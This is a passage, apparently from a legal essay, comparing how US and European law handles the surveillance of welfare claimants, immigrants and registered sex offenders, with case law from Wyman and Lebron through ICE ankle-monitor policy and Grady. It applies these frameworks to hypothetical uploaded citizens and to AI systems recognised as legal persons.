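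The court also relied on the fact that no discrepancy found on a visit had led to a prosecution for welfare fraud. The majority took this as proof that the visits were not criminal investigations, but it could equally have meant that the investigators were finding little fraud.

Later evidence supports that second reading. In 2014 Hilda Chan, a lawyer working with a local welfare rights group, reported that the county had been inflating the rate at which visits detected or prevented fraud. Markovitz writes that a state audit confirmed the county was miscoding its data. After the county corrected its coding, its figures showed that most visits did not lead it to deny or reduce benefits, and that the programme cost far more than it saved. The county had made more than 118,000 visits by 2005. Its elected supervisors ended the programme in April 2021, after the federal and state lawsuits had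 failed.

### Florida's drug tests

The government lost *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* in the Eleventh Circuit in 2014. A 2011 Florida law required every applicant for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which replaced the programme James had used, to pass a urine drug test. Luis Lebron, a Navy veteran and student, was raising a five-year-old son and caring for his disabled mother. He signed the consent form but later refused the test. The state denied his application, although he met every other condition. He and his son could have received at most $241 a month.

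Nobody disputed that a urine test is a search, so Florida could not argue, as New York had, that there was no search. The state said it needed the tests to make sure parents were ready for work, to protect their children, and to prevent the misuse of public money. The Eleventh Circuit accepted these aims as legitimate but found nothing special about them. Florida could not test all parents to protect all children, and every public programme has an interest in spending its money properly. In an earlier ruling in the case, Judge Jordan had observed that Florida could not test every student with a state scholarship on that ground.

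The court also refused to treat consent as a separate justification, and considered the applicant's agreement only as one factor in whether the search was reasonable. It left some room for conditions that a programme needs. A state that offered free drug treatment, for example, might have to test patients to see whether the treatment was working. Florida's cash aid had no such connection with drug testing.

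The test results did not help Florida's case. Between July and October 2011, 108 of the 4,046 applicants who took the test failed it, or 2.67 percent. Another 2,306 people who otherwise qualified did not complete their applications and submit test results. Florida argued that many of them were drug users whom the test had deterred. The court replied that they might just as well have objected to the search, lacked the money for the test, or been unable to reach a laboratory. Applicants had to pay $24 to $45 in advance and were reimbursed only if they passed.

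The failure rate among all these applicants could have been anywhere from under 2 percent, if none of the 2,306 would have failed, to 38 percent, if all of them would have. In an earlier Florida study, conducted between 1999 and 2000, researchers gave applicants a questionnaire designed to detect drug abuse and required a urine test from those whose answers suggested a problem. Of the 6,462 people who completed their applications, 335 (5.2 percent) failed the test. The researchers found that people who passed and people who failed dropped out at about the same rate, which suggests that the test was not driving drug users away. They also found no evidence that those who failed were less likely to find work.

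The earlier study would have missed any drug user whose answers raised no concern. About 27 percent of its applicants dropped out, compared with 36 percent in 2011, when everyone had to take the test. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since the 2011 count included only people who met the other conditions, but the difference means Florida's argument could be partly right. The court didn't have to decide how many of the missing applicants used drugs, because Florida had to prove that its applicants had an unusual drug problem and had not done so. The ACLU of Florida (2014), which opposed the law, cited a 2012 review that found the state had spent more reimbursing people for tests than it saved.

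The two appeals courts differed mainly in what they required the government to prove. The Ninth Circuit counted protecting public money as a special need and accepted a rise in denials as a sign that the visits worked. The Eleventh Circuit treated the same aim as ordinary and asked for evidence. Part of the difference comes from what officials were looking for. A family qualifies only if a child lives at home, whereas drug use affected eligibility only because Florida had added a rule about it. But a home search is at least as intrusive as a urine test, and the county's need to check where people lived does not explain why it sent fraud investigators without an appointment.

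### A separate Fourth Amendment for the poor?

Budd (2010), in *A Fourth Amendment for the Poor Alone*, argues that courts have made the poor a "subconstitutional class". On his account, judges treat poverty as a moral fault and accept it in place of the individualised suspicion they would require for anyone else. His main argument extends the reasoning in *Sanchez*. If preventing improper payments justifies searching every welfare applicant's home, it also justifies searching the home of everyone who claims a tax credit that depends on conditions there. No court would accept that, so Budd concludes that the rule depends on whether the person being searched is poor.

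Budd was criticising a case he had lost, as he represented the plaintiffs in *Sanchez*. His comparison is still good, but it does not quite establish his explanation. The Ninth Circuit judges said that a Supreme Court precedent bound them, and a judge may follow a precedent without sharing any prejudice behind it. The question of prejudice therefore goes back to *Wyman*, where Blackmun never explained why a mother on welfare needed closer watching than other mothers. The rule also does not cover all poor people, since those who never apply for aid receive no visit, although a family with no other income has little choice but to apply.

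Christopher Slobogin has written of a "poverty exception" to the Fourth Amendment, and Michele Gilman has argued that privacy law in general protects the poor less well. Khiara Bridges's *The Poverty of Privacy Rights* (2017) goes further, arguing that poor mothers effectively have no privacy rights because the law treats their poverty as a sign of bad character. *Lebron* is evidence against the broadest version of this claim. The Eleventh Circuit said that poverty does not strip applicants of their legitimate expectations of privacy, and the state restored aid to about 1,727 families after losing at an early stage of the case. Courts have given the poor some protection, but how much has depended on where they lived and what kind of search they faced.

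*Automating Inequality* (2018), by Virginia Eubanks, examines data rather than visits. One example is a model that a Pennsylvania county used to predict which children were at risk of abuse or neglect. The model drew heavily on records of public services. Families that paid privately for counselling or drug treatment left fewer records that could count against them. A government that collects more information about one group will tend to find more problems in that group, even if its members behave no worse than other people.

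### Checking claimants' data in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch government used a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It combined different public bodies' records on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged people for investigation without an official having to enter their homes. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

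The Dutch court accepted that the government could legitimately try to prevent fraud and use new technology to do so. But the state would not disclose how SyRI identified people as risks, so people could not find out why they had been flagged, and the court could not check whether the interference was justified. The authorities had also used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which risked treating low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. An American court following *Wyman* might never have reached these questions, because it could have ended its analysis by finding that claimants were free not to apply.

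A 2025 British law lets the benefits department require banks to find and report accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules, for instance by holding too much in savings. Officials then decide whether to investigate. This is much less intrusive than having an investigator inspect a claimant's bedroom, and savings limits are a real condition of some benefits. Still, banks have to check people whom nobody suspects, simply because they claim benefits. The checks are also far cheaper than sending an investigator, so the state has less reason to limit how many people it checks.

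Publishing the source code of the automated inspector that Bostrom and Shulman suggested would answer the complaint in the Dutch judgment that nobody could see how SyRI worked. But a state would still need to justify sending the inspector to people it had no reason to suspect.

### Applying the ground to the uploaded citizen

The uploaded citizen pays for her own computing and takes no public money, so she has no public spending to account for. A government could argue that it helps her indirectly, perhaps by subsidising the electricity for her server, but that argument would let the state inspect almost anyone's home. As Douglas noted in his dissent, airlines, broadcasters and scientists also received public support in 1969.

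Suppose instead that the state treated computing as the benefit, and allowed her to run only if she accepted inspection. On Blackmun's reasoning, this would not be a search, because she could refuse, and then nobody would read her mind and her computing would merely stop. But an upload whose computing stopped could do nothing until somebody else chose to restart her, whereas James lost her income when she refused but could still look for work or ask her relatives for help. Marshall's complaint that James had lost far more than the warehouse owner would be much stronger here.

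The state would have stronger grounds for inspecting a digital mind that had accepted a computing allowance from it. Officials would then have a good reason to check that one person was not claiming for several. Shulman and Bostrom worried that copies could exhaust a basic income, and even Douglas allowed that in some tenements "one baby will do service to several women". But the state could detect this fraud by counting the copies and measuring how much computing each one used, without knowing what any of them was thinking. The Eleventh Circuit required a close connection between the condition and the programme, which would probably rule out reading the recipient's mind. The Ninth Circuit would give the recipient less protection, since it said the government need not choose the least intrusive method.

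Blackmun's concern for the child has no obvious counterpart in the uploaded citizen's case. The nearest is the fear that a digital mind might create conscious beings in its own thoughts and mistreat them, but she has only the abilities she had as a biological human, so she is no more able to do this than her neighbours are. Even the safeguards in *Wyman* would count against the statute, because it allows officials to read her mind without notice at any hour. These readings resemble the early-morning raids, on which Blackmun did not rule, more than a caseworker's appointment.

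An AI system legally recognised as a person would be in the same position if it supported itself. The state might argue that the system still owed the public something because public money had helped to train it, but Florida also paid for part of the education of Judge Jordan's scholarship students and did not acquire a right to search them.

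## Immigrants, who are watched because they are not citizens

A government may watch foreigners even if they have no conviction and receive no public money. In the United States the legal basis is the plenary power doctrine, under which Congress has almost complete control over which foreigners may enter and remain, and courts seldom overrule its choices. The doctrine covers admission and removal rather than surveillance, but for more than a century the U.S. government has justified registering and tracking immigrants on the ground that it must be able to find people in order to remove them.

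### Certificates for Chinese labourers

Open Casebook's *Constitutional Foundations* traces the doctrine to anxiety about Asian immigration in the late nineteenth century, before which the United States had no deportation. In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar a Chinese labourer who had lived in the country from re-entering after a visit to China. Four years later, the Court considered labourers who had never left the United States.

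The Geary Act of 1892 gave Chinese labourers who were lawfully in the United States one year to apply for a certificate of residence. After that, officials could arrest any labourer without one, and a judge had to order his deportation unless he proved that illness, accident or some other unavoidable cause had kept him from applying. He also needed a "credible white witness" to prove that he had been living in the country when the act passed, as EBSCO's *Fong Yue Ting v. United States* explains. One of the three men whose cases reached the Supreme Court could produce only Chinese witnesses.

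The Court upheld the act by five votes to three in *Fong Yue Ting v. United States* (1893). It called the power to expel foreigners "an inherent and inalienable right of every sovereign nation", and reasoned that Congress could therefore set up a system to register and identify "any class of aliens". It also held that deportation was not punishment for a crime, so the men had no right to a jury trial.

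The step from removal to registration is reasonable if the register only records who may stay. The Geary Act went further by making a man with every right to remain deportable if he lacked the certificate. Justice Field, who had written the Court's opinion in the 1889 case, dissented. He thought expelling people who had settled with the government's consent was quite different from keeping newcomers out. Justice Brewer, also dissenting, warned that Congress could later use the same power against other groups.

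### Pennsylvania's identity cards

In 1939 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring most foreigners aged 18 or over to register every year, pay a dollar, carry an identity card at all times and show it to any police officer who asked. The next year Congress passed the Alien Registration Act, which required foreigners to register and give their fingerprints. Registration began at age fourteen, according to Quimbee's *Hines, Secretary of Labor & Industry of Pennsylvania v. Davidowitz*.

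The federal act was milder in other ways. Nobody had to carry a card, only a wilful failure to register was a crime, and officials could show the records only to people chosen by the immigration commissioner with the Attorney General's approval. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not enforce its own registration law alongside the federal one. Federal lawyers had argued that Congress wanted to protect foreigners from, in the dissent's words, "the harassments of intrusive police surveillance", and the majority largely agreed.

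The Court held only that a state could not add compulsory identity cards to a federal scheme that had left them out, not that such cards were unconstitutional. In 1952 Congress itself required registered foreigners aged 18 or over to carry proof of registration at all times, and that rule is still law.

### Strict review for the states, deference to Congress

Foreigners later won strong protection against discrimination by the states. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania law that denied foreigners some welfare payments and an Arizona law that made them wait 15 years. Justice Blackmun wrote the opinion five months after his ruling against Barbara James. He held that state rules based on alienage, the status of being a foreigner, are "inherently suspect", so a state must show that it has a compelling reason for such a rule and could not achieve its aim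 with a less discriminatory one. He called foreigners a prime example of a "discrete and insular" minority, a group that cannot easily protect itself through ordinary politics.

New York tried to avoid this test in *Nyquist v. Mauclet* (1977). The state denied student aid to some resident foreigners but gave it to those who had applied for citizenship or promised to apply once eligible. It argued that its law therefore distinguished between groups of foreigners, not between foreigners and citizens. The Supreme Court applied strict review anyway because the law harmed only foreigners, and the chance to seek citizenship did not excuse that harm.

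Congress faces a much weaker test. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), a unanimous Court upheld a rule that let foreigners join part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, only if they were permanent residents and had lived in the country for five years. One plaintiff, Espinosa, had been a permanent resident since 1971 but could not meet the five-year condition. Justice Stevens, who later dissented in *Samson*, wrote that Congress regularly makes rules for foreigners that would be "unacceptable if applied to citizens".

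The usual explanation for the split is that states have no part in deciding who may enter the country, whereas Congress must be free to respond to wars, refugees and relations with other governments. That explains why Congress needs flexibility over admission, but it does less to explain why foreigners need less protection from Congress once they live in the country, since they can't vote in federal elections either.

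A foreigner on the street keeps some protection even against the federal government. *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued in October by the US District Court for the Central District of California, addressed claims that agents around Los Angeles were stopping people because they looked Latino and working class. The judge wrote that an agent needs reasonable suspicion about a particular person before detaining him for immigration purposes, and cannot choose whom to stop by race alone. The protection may not last, because the Supreme Court suspended an earlier order in the same case in September 2025. Still, nobody in the case disputed that the Fourth Amendment applied. The plenary power lets Congress decide who may stay, but it has not made every immigrant subject to search as Donald Samson was.

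### Special registration after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Justice Department started the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System. Border officers photographed, fingerprinted and questioned certain visitors as they arrived. The programme also covered males aged 16 or over who were already in the country on temporary visas and came from any of 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities. They had to report to an immigration office by a deadline set for their nationality. Officers there fingerprinted and photographed them and questioned them under oath. After that, they had to report changes of address and could leave the country only through approved ports.

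About 83,000 men registered inside the country, and the government began removal proceedings against roughly 13,800 of them, or one in six. Most of these cases involved visa violations. Officials said they had found 11 people with suspected links to terrorism, but no terrorism conviction is known to have come from the programme. The one-in-six figure is not evidence that these men broke immigration rules more often than other visitors, because the government did not call in men from other countries.

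In 2008 the Second Circuit rejected a discrimination claim against the programme, which shows how much the plenary power allows. Courts would apply their strictest review to a rule that made citizens report to the police because of their ancestry. But the court accepted nationality as a ground for calling in foreigners, even though it was an easily observed stand-in for dangerousness.

The programme ended for administrative reasons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had taken it over, removed every country from the list in 2011 because newer systems already recorded the same information about people entering the United States. It repealed the remaining rules in December 2016.

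### Registration in 2025

The duty to register under the 1940 act remained in force, but for decades the government had no form that most people who had crossed the border unlawfully could use. DHS created one in 2025. From April 11 of that year, foreigners aged 14 or over who had not already registered and were staying for 30 days or more had to submit their details and give fingerprints. Adults had to carry proof of registration. Permanent residents and most people who had entered on visas counted as already registered.

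An unauthorised immigrant now had to register, which told the government where to find him, or commit an offence punishable by up to six months in prison. Immigrant groups sued, but a federal judge let the rule take effect without deciding whether it was lawful. He found that the groups had no standing, meaning that they had not shown an injury that entitled them to bring the case.

Congress wrote this duty, and a defender could fairly say that the government was merely enforcing it. But when Congress made registration compulsory in 1940, it also restricted who could see the records, and the *Hines* majority treated the milder federal scheme as protection for foreigners. A register that officials use mainly to find people for removal differs from that scheme, even if the duty to register comes from the same statute.

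### Ankle monitors and phone check-ins

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a programme called Alternatives to Detention to monitor many people it does not detain while their cases continue or while they wait for removal. Most participants use SmartLINK, a phone application that checks their faces and locations. Others wear a GPS device on the ankle or wrist, which tracks them continuously.

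*ICE monitora quase 54 mil imigrantes com tornozeleiras eletrônicas nos EUA* (Gazeta News, August 2026) reported that about 184,000 people were in the programme. More than 127,000 had to check in through SmartLINK, and nearly 54,000 wore ankle monitors, up from about 17,000 at the start of 2025. ICE was watching people more closely, but the programme had not grown and was far below its peak of roughly 370,000 people under President Biden.

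The change followed a memo of June 9, 2025, by Dawnisha Helland, then an acting assistant director at ICE. She told officers to use ankle monitors "whenever possible" and to put wrist devices on pregnant women, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*. Officers could no longer release people on a written promise to appear without some form of monitoring. Participants who already had a removal order and had been checking in remotely now had to report in person.

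ICE did not publish the memo at first and later released only a redacted version. In November 2026, two nonprofit groups were still asking a court in Charlotte to make it publish the rest. According to WHQR's *Immigrant rights groups in Charlotte federal court press ICE to publish ankle* (2026), government lawyers said that ICE had mistakenly released a full copy, which had become public through another case. For over a year, a participant who wanted to challenge his ankle monitor might not have known which rule required it.

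A class action filed in June 2026, *M.O. v. Helland*, challenges the memo. The plaintiffs argue that ICE had to assess each person and explain its change of policy. The Straits Times' *Asylum seekers in US sue over ICE requiring more tracking devices* reports that all five plaintiffs had been checking in regularly before they received the devices. One said she lost a cleaning job because customers did not want to see an employee with an ankle monitor. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

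### Whether monitoring replaces detention

The government's best argument for ankle monitors is that detention could be worse. Someone whom ICE might lawfully detain can instead work and live with his family while wearing a monitor. The state also has an interest in preventing people from absconding, because it cannot enforce a removal order against someone it cannot find. DHS told Scripps News that ankle monitors let officers track people more accurately than the phone application does (*The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, 2026).

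Comparing monitoring with detention supports monitoring only if the person would otherwise be detained. The Amica Center for Immigrant Rights' *Lawsuit targets new ICE rule causing widespread harm through GPS monitoring* (2026), an announcement by one of the groups behind the class action, claims ICE put devices on people it had already found to be neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Talking Points Memo's *What It's Really Like to Live With an ICE-Issued Ankle Monitor* describes a woman whose release required a $10,000 bond, which she would forfeit if she failed to appear. A charity paid it, and ICE fitted an ankle monitor as soon as she left the jail. Staff at bond funds said officials had rarely combined bonds with monitors before, because a bond already gives a person a reason to appear.

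The programme's own numbers support the critics. The number of participants stayed about the same while the number of ankle monitors tripled. If monitors were mainly replacing detention, the number of participants should have risen as people left detention centres. Gazeta News reports that executives at GEO Group, whose subsidiary runs the programme, told investors that many people now wearing ankle monitors had previously been monitored by less intrusive methods. GEO charges ICE just over $2 a day for an ankle monitor and about $0.96 for SmartLINK, so it profits from the change and had little reason to invent this account.

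It is harder to tell whether the monitors prevent absconding. About 98 percent of participants attend their court hearings, according to The Straits Times, but most of them have been using the phone application, and the figure does not show how many would have attended without monitoring. According to Law360's *Groups Seek Records On ICE 'Ankle Monitoring For All' Policy* (2026), the groups suing in Charlotte cite reports that participants comply less often than other immigrants. Those reports do not settle the question either, because officers may have enrolled the people they trusted least, who would comply less often even if monitoring helped.

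DHS also defends the monitors by pointing out that American citizens may have to wear GPS devices as a condition of release, but a judge usually decides whether a particular defendant needs one. In Colorado, an immigration judge released Khristyne Batz Barreno on bond without ordering GPS monitoring, and ICE required an ankle monitor anyway. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that ICE could not add the condition by itself, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge says ICE cannot impose monitoring conditions beyond immigration judge's order* (2026). He noted that courts have treated GPS monitoring as a form of custody. If that is right, people on ankle monitors are still partly in detention, and ICE should need a reason to keep them there.

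Regular check-ins also make the people who comply with them easy to arrest. Chancely Fanfan, a Haitian minister, had entered the country legally to seek asylum and attended every hearing and check-in, according to his lawyers. ICE detained him at a routine check-in in 2025 and held him until December. In November 2026 Judge Dana Sabraw temporarily barred ICE from detaining people like Fanfan again unless it first finds that each person's circumstances have changed enough to make them dangerous or likely to flee. KPBS's *San Diego judge temporarily blocks ICE from redetaining people at check-ins* (2026) reports that the order covers only San Diego and Imperial counties, although a judge in San Francisco has issued a similar one.

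DHS told Scripps News that anyone worried about wearing a monitor should accept $3,000 and a free flight home. Critics believe the policy is meant to push people into leaving. The statement doesn't prove that motive, but DHS does treat leaving as the remedy for being monitored, even for people with pending asylum claims who may have good reason to fear going home.

### GPS tags in Britain

Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, has used GPS tags since 2021 to monitor foreigners who face deportation after a criminal conviction. In June 2022 it began a pilot that extended tagging to some people who had arrived by small boat or other irregular routes, whether or not they had a conviction. It wanted to learn whether tags would help it keep in contact with asylum claimants and reduce absconding. Up to 600 people wore tags in the pilot, which ended in December 2023.

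In March 2024 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive it was to record a person's location at all hours. The Home Office had not shown why it needed to do so or whether something less intrusive would work, and it had not told people clearly what it would do with their data. The Commissioner ordered it to correct its assessment and privacy notices even though the pilot had finished, because officials could still see the location records. Such records were collected to stop migrants disappearing, but Home Office policy also let officials use them to test a migrant's claim to have a family life in Britain when deciding whether he could stay.

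Two months later the High Court found that the Home Office had tagged several migrants unlawfully, partly because it had not carried out the regular reviews its own rules required. Neither finding prohibited tagging. The Home Office can still tag a migrant if it can justify doing so in his case under Article 8 of the European Convention, a much stricter requirement than the Helland memo placed on ICE.

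### Tax and health records

Immigration authorities can also find people through records that other agencies collected for different purposes. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, agreed to give ICE the addresses of people ICE was investigating. ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS handed over 47,289 before a judge blocked the policy in November.

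After scandals under President Nixon, Congress prohibited the IRS from sharing tax records with other agencies except under strict conditions. An agency that wants a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax must first supply the taxpayer's name and the address it already has. The IRS answered requests that listed the address as, for example, "Unknown Address". In February 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by not checking for a proper address, according to Law & Crime's *IRS violated internal rules over 42,000 times by giving ICE taxpayer information*.

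Two panels of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached different results, which are compatible if the IRS may answer a proper request about one person but not run an automatic search on a million people. FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* reports that one panel refused in February 2026 to block the agreement, because the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. In September another panel, which was judging how the agencies had handled the requests, upheld Kollar-Kotelly's November order. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) reports that Judge Pillard wrote that the agencies had processed millions of records "without any individual review".

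MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports that ICE had named the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million people, and that the ruling still permits the agencies to share data when they follow the statute.

Health records had less protection. In June 2025 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, gave DHS data about people enrolled in several states. Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria stopped ICE from using those states' data. In December he let ICE use basic details, such as addresses and immigration status, because he found that federal law clearly authorised this, but he still blocked access to medical information. In a dispute over food aid, another federal judge ruled in October 2025 that the Department of Agriculture could not cut funds to states that refused to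 hand over recipients' records.

The tax law protected immigrants better because Congress had written it for every taxpayer. Voters who would not object to ICE having an immigrant's address may well object to the IRS sharing their own. Congress could still amend the law, but a protection that citizens also use would be harder to weaken than one that covered only foreigners. Sharing also hurts the agencies that collect the data, since immigrants who fear it may avoid doctors and tax offices.

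### A citizen before the upload, and an AI that never was one

If the law accepts that an uploaded citizen is the same person as before, she is still a citizen, and rules that the plenary power allows only for foreigners do not apply to her. In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot take away a person's citizenship without her consent.

A government could dispute that she is the same person, arguing that the citizen died during the upload and that the mind now on the server is a new one that has never belonged to any country. The plenary power could not settle this argument, because Congress has that power only over people who are already foreigners. A statute might instead require everyone to renounce citizenship before uploading. As with Donald Samson's form, her signature would prove little if she had no real alternative.

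An AI system that the law later recognised as a person would be in a weaker position. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to all persons "born or naturalized in the United States". The system's lawyers could argue that it was born in the data centre where its developer trained it, but no court has considered such a claim. If they lost, the system would be a foreigner with no country of its own, and Congress could rely on *Mathews* to give it fewer rights than citizens have. *Graham* might still protect it from a state's surveillance law because, like the foreigners in that case, it would belong to a minority that cannot vote.

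The idea of a sovereign controlling its borders fits an AI system poorly, because the system did not arrive from anywhere and there may be nowhere to send it. Some human immigrants also have nowhere to go, because the country they came from no longer exists or will not take them back. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the government generally cannot detain such people indefinitely after ordering their removal. But it can supervise them after release for as long as no country will take them. This is the closest immigration law comes to permanent surveillance, and an AI system with no nationality could be treated the same way.

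Immigrants who want to stay can end this monitoring by naturalising. An applicant usually must have been a permanent resident for five years, show good character, pass English and civics tests, and take an oath. After the oath, ICE has no more authority to track him than any other citizen, although his birthplace and ancestry have not changed. Congress could similarly end the special monitoring of an AI system after a set number of years without serious wrongdoing.

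Naturalisation would not help the uploaded citizen, because she is already a citizen and the state monitors her anyway under the statute. She could not leave the tier by emigrating if other countries had the same law, or by changing what she runs on unless somebody learned to put her back into a brain. She would need a procedure that ended the monitoring while she remained an upload, such as a hearing at which the state had to show why it should continue to read her mind in particular. Under the reasoning in *Nyquist*, offering such a procedure would not excuse the way the state treated uploads still waiting for their hearings.

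Citizenship would end the monitoring, but many of the people in ICE's programme cannot apply for it because they have no route to the permanent residence it requires. A similar way out of monitoring would help very few AI systems if they first needed a status that the government seldom granted.

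## Registered offenders, who are monitored after the sentence ends

A parolee's surveillance is part of his sentence and ends with it. A registered sex offender may have to report to the police for the rest of his life after finishing his sentence, and some American states also track him by satellite. Courts in the United States have mostly allowed this by treating it as civil regulation rather than punishment. Of the human surveillance tiers, this one is closest in form to the statute that covers the uploaded citizen, because both can be permanent, apply to a whole class and carry the civil label.

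Whether registration counts as punishment or regulation matters because the Constitution restricts punishment much more tightly. A state can punish someone only after a criminal trial or a guilty plea, and the ban on ex post facto laws prevents it from increasing the punishment for a crime after the person has committed it. If registration is regulation, a legislature can impose it by ordinary statute on people whose cases ended decades ago.

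### How Alaska's registry escaped the rules on punishment

Two men who had left prison in 1990, after serving sentences for sexually abusing children, challenged Alaska's registry in *Smith v. Doe* (2003). The state's 1994 registration law made them give the police their addresses, employers and other details, much of which the state put on the internet. Offenders had to confirm their details every year for 15 years if they had a single, less serious conviction, or four times a year for life if they had an aggravated offence or more than one offence.

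The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three, using a test with two steps. A court first asks whether the legislature meant to punish, and if it did, the law is punishment. If the legislature meant to regulate, the court asks whether the law is so punitive in purpose or effect that it overrides that intention. The challenger has to show this by "the clearest proof". The Court considered five factors at the second step:

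- whether history has regarded the measure as punishment
- whether it restrains the person
- whether it promotes the traditional aims of punishment, which are retribution and deterrence
- whether it has a rational connection to some other purpose
- whether it is excessive for that purpose

The factors come from *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963), in which the Court held that Congress could not take away men's citizenship for leaving the country to avoid the draft unless it gave them a criminal trial.

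Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority in *Smith*, found that Alaska meant to protect the public. He compared its website to an archive of criminal records that people could choose to visit. Registrants could live and work where they liked and did not have to update their details in person. He accepted that registration might deter crime but noted that many regulations do. He wrote that a state may make reasonable judgments about a class of offenders without assessing how dangerous each one is.

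Justice Ginsburg's dissent described one of the two men, who had completed treatment, remarried and started a business. A court had found him rehabilitated and given him custody of a daughter. He still had to report four times a year for life, and nothing he did could shorten this requirement.

On the same day, the Court rejected a different challenge in *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe*. A registrant had asked for a hearing to show that he was not currently dangerous. The Court held that Connecticut required registration because of a person's conviction, whether or not the person was dangerous, so the hearing could not change whether he had to register. He had already been able to contest his conviction in criminal court. A legislature can therefore avoid individual review of dangerousness by basing registration on conviction alone, although the Court left open whether such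 a rule might be unconstitutional for some other reason.

Alaska's highest court later held, in 2008, that applying the state's law to people who had offended before it took effect violated the Alaska constitution, as the Michigan Supreme Court noted in *People v Kardasz* (2025). The law did not distinguish offenders by risk or let them show that they posed none.

### Michigan's stricter registry

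Michigan's offender registry began in 1994 as a list that only the police could see. The legislature later made it public, and a 2006 amendment prohibited registrants from living, working or loitering within 1,000 feet of a school. In 2011 the legislature sorted registrants into three levels according to their offences.

In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held that the 2006 and 2011 amendments were punishment, so the state could not apply them to people who had offended earlier. The court relied on the school zones, the frequent reporting in person, and the publication of each registrant's level, which suggested how dangerous the person was even though nobody had assessed them. It also found little evidence that the restrictions kept anyone safe. The court could rule this way despite *Smith* because Alaska's law had been much less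 restrictive.

Michigan rewrote the law in 2021. It removed the school zones and stopped publishing the levels, but it kept most of the reporting duties. Registrants at the top level must report in person four times a year for life, and must tell the police within three business days if they move or change jobs. They cannot ask to leave the registry on the grounds of old age, illness, low risk or decades of good conduct. The few exceptions cover people judged as juveniles and some consensual acts between young people.

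In *Does v. Whitmer*, a federal district court ruled in 2024 that the new law was still punishment, so Michigan could not apply it to earlier offenders. The court also held that requiring registrants to report all their online names violated their freedom of speech. In 2025 it blocked several more duties, including reporting every telephone number a registrant used, because the law described them too vaguely. The state appealed, and in June 2025 the Sixth Circuit suspended the judgment until it decided the case. The appeal was still pending in December, when Michigan's highest court ruled on the same law.

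That ruling concerned Robert Kardasz, who was serving 25 to 40 years for sexually assaulting his five-year-old daughter and would have to register for life after his release. Five of the seven justices held that the 2021 law is punishment even for people who committed sexual crimes. They thought it resembled parole and public shaming, and they saw it as a sign of retribution that a registrant's duties depended on his crime and not on an assessment of his risk. They also found the law excessive for its stated purpose of public safety, partly because many registrants had no chance to show that they no longer needed monitoring.

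Kardasz still lost. The court decided that lifetime registration was not grossly disproportionate to his grave crime, so it did not violate the Michigan constitution's ban on "cruel or unusual" punishment. Kardasz had offered no evidence about his own risk of reoffending. Justice Zahra agreed that Kardasz should lose but would have followed *Smith* and treated the registry as regulation rather than punishment. Zahra pointed out that only the most dangerous group had to register for life.

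If a court rules that registration is punishment, the legislature cannot increase a registrant's burden after his crime, and courts can compare that burden with what he did. The ruling does not entitle him to a hearing on whether he is still dangerous.

### Satellite tracking in North Carolina

North Carolina courts also treated satellite tracking as a civil measure, but the most successful challengers argued that it was an unreasonable search. Torrey Grady had committed sexual offences at 17 and 26. He left prison in January 2009 with no conditions on his release and a certificate that his rights of citizenship had been restored. More than a year later, the state wrote that he would probably have to wear a tracking device because his two convictions made him a "recidivist". In 2013 a judge ordered him to wear it for life.

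North Carolina's courts reasoned that earlier rulings on GPS searches did not apply to a civil monitoring programme. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), holding that a state conducts a search when it attaches a device to someone's body, without consent, to track his movements. A civil law can avoid the ban on retroactive punishment, but it is still subject to the Fourth Amendment. The Court sent the case back to the state's courts to decide whether the search was reasonable.

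In *State v. Grady* (2019), the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that Grady's lifetime satellite monitoring was an unreasonable search. He wore an ankle monitor weighing about half a pound. To charge it, he had to spend two hours a day attached to the wall by a 15-foot cord, which the judges calculated came to a month each year. When the battery ran low, the monitor played a spoken message instructing him to charge it, and repeated the message until he touched the device. Officers also came to his home every three months to check the equipment.

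The law required lifetime tracking for anyone with two registrable offences, and no judge had decided that Grady in particular needed it. The rule could cover a man who had twice tried to arrange a meeting with a teenager online, even if the teenager was really an undercover officer. A wearer could eventually ask the state's parole commission to remove the device. Between 2010 and 2015 the commission received 16 such requests from people under lifetime tracking and refused them all.

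The state also had no evidence that tracking worked. It could not identify any case since the programme began in 2007 in which the device had helped to catch a sex offender or clear a suspect. Under its policy, officers had to review the movements of supervised offenders three times a week, but there was no such instruction for people like Grady who had finished their supervision. The state could not rely on the special needs doctrine either, because its lawyers said the programme was meant to help the police investigate sex offenders and catch them quickly, which is ordinary law enforcement.

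The state argued that Grady's convictions and his place on the registry had permanently reduced his privacy. The majority accepted this for the facts he had to register, such as his address, but not for his body or his daily movements. It distinguished him from parolees such as Donald Samson because Grady had finished his sentence.

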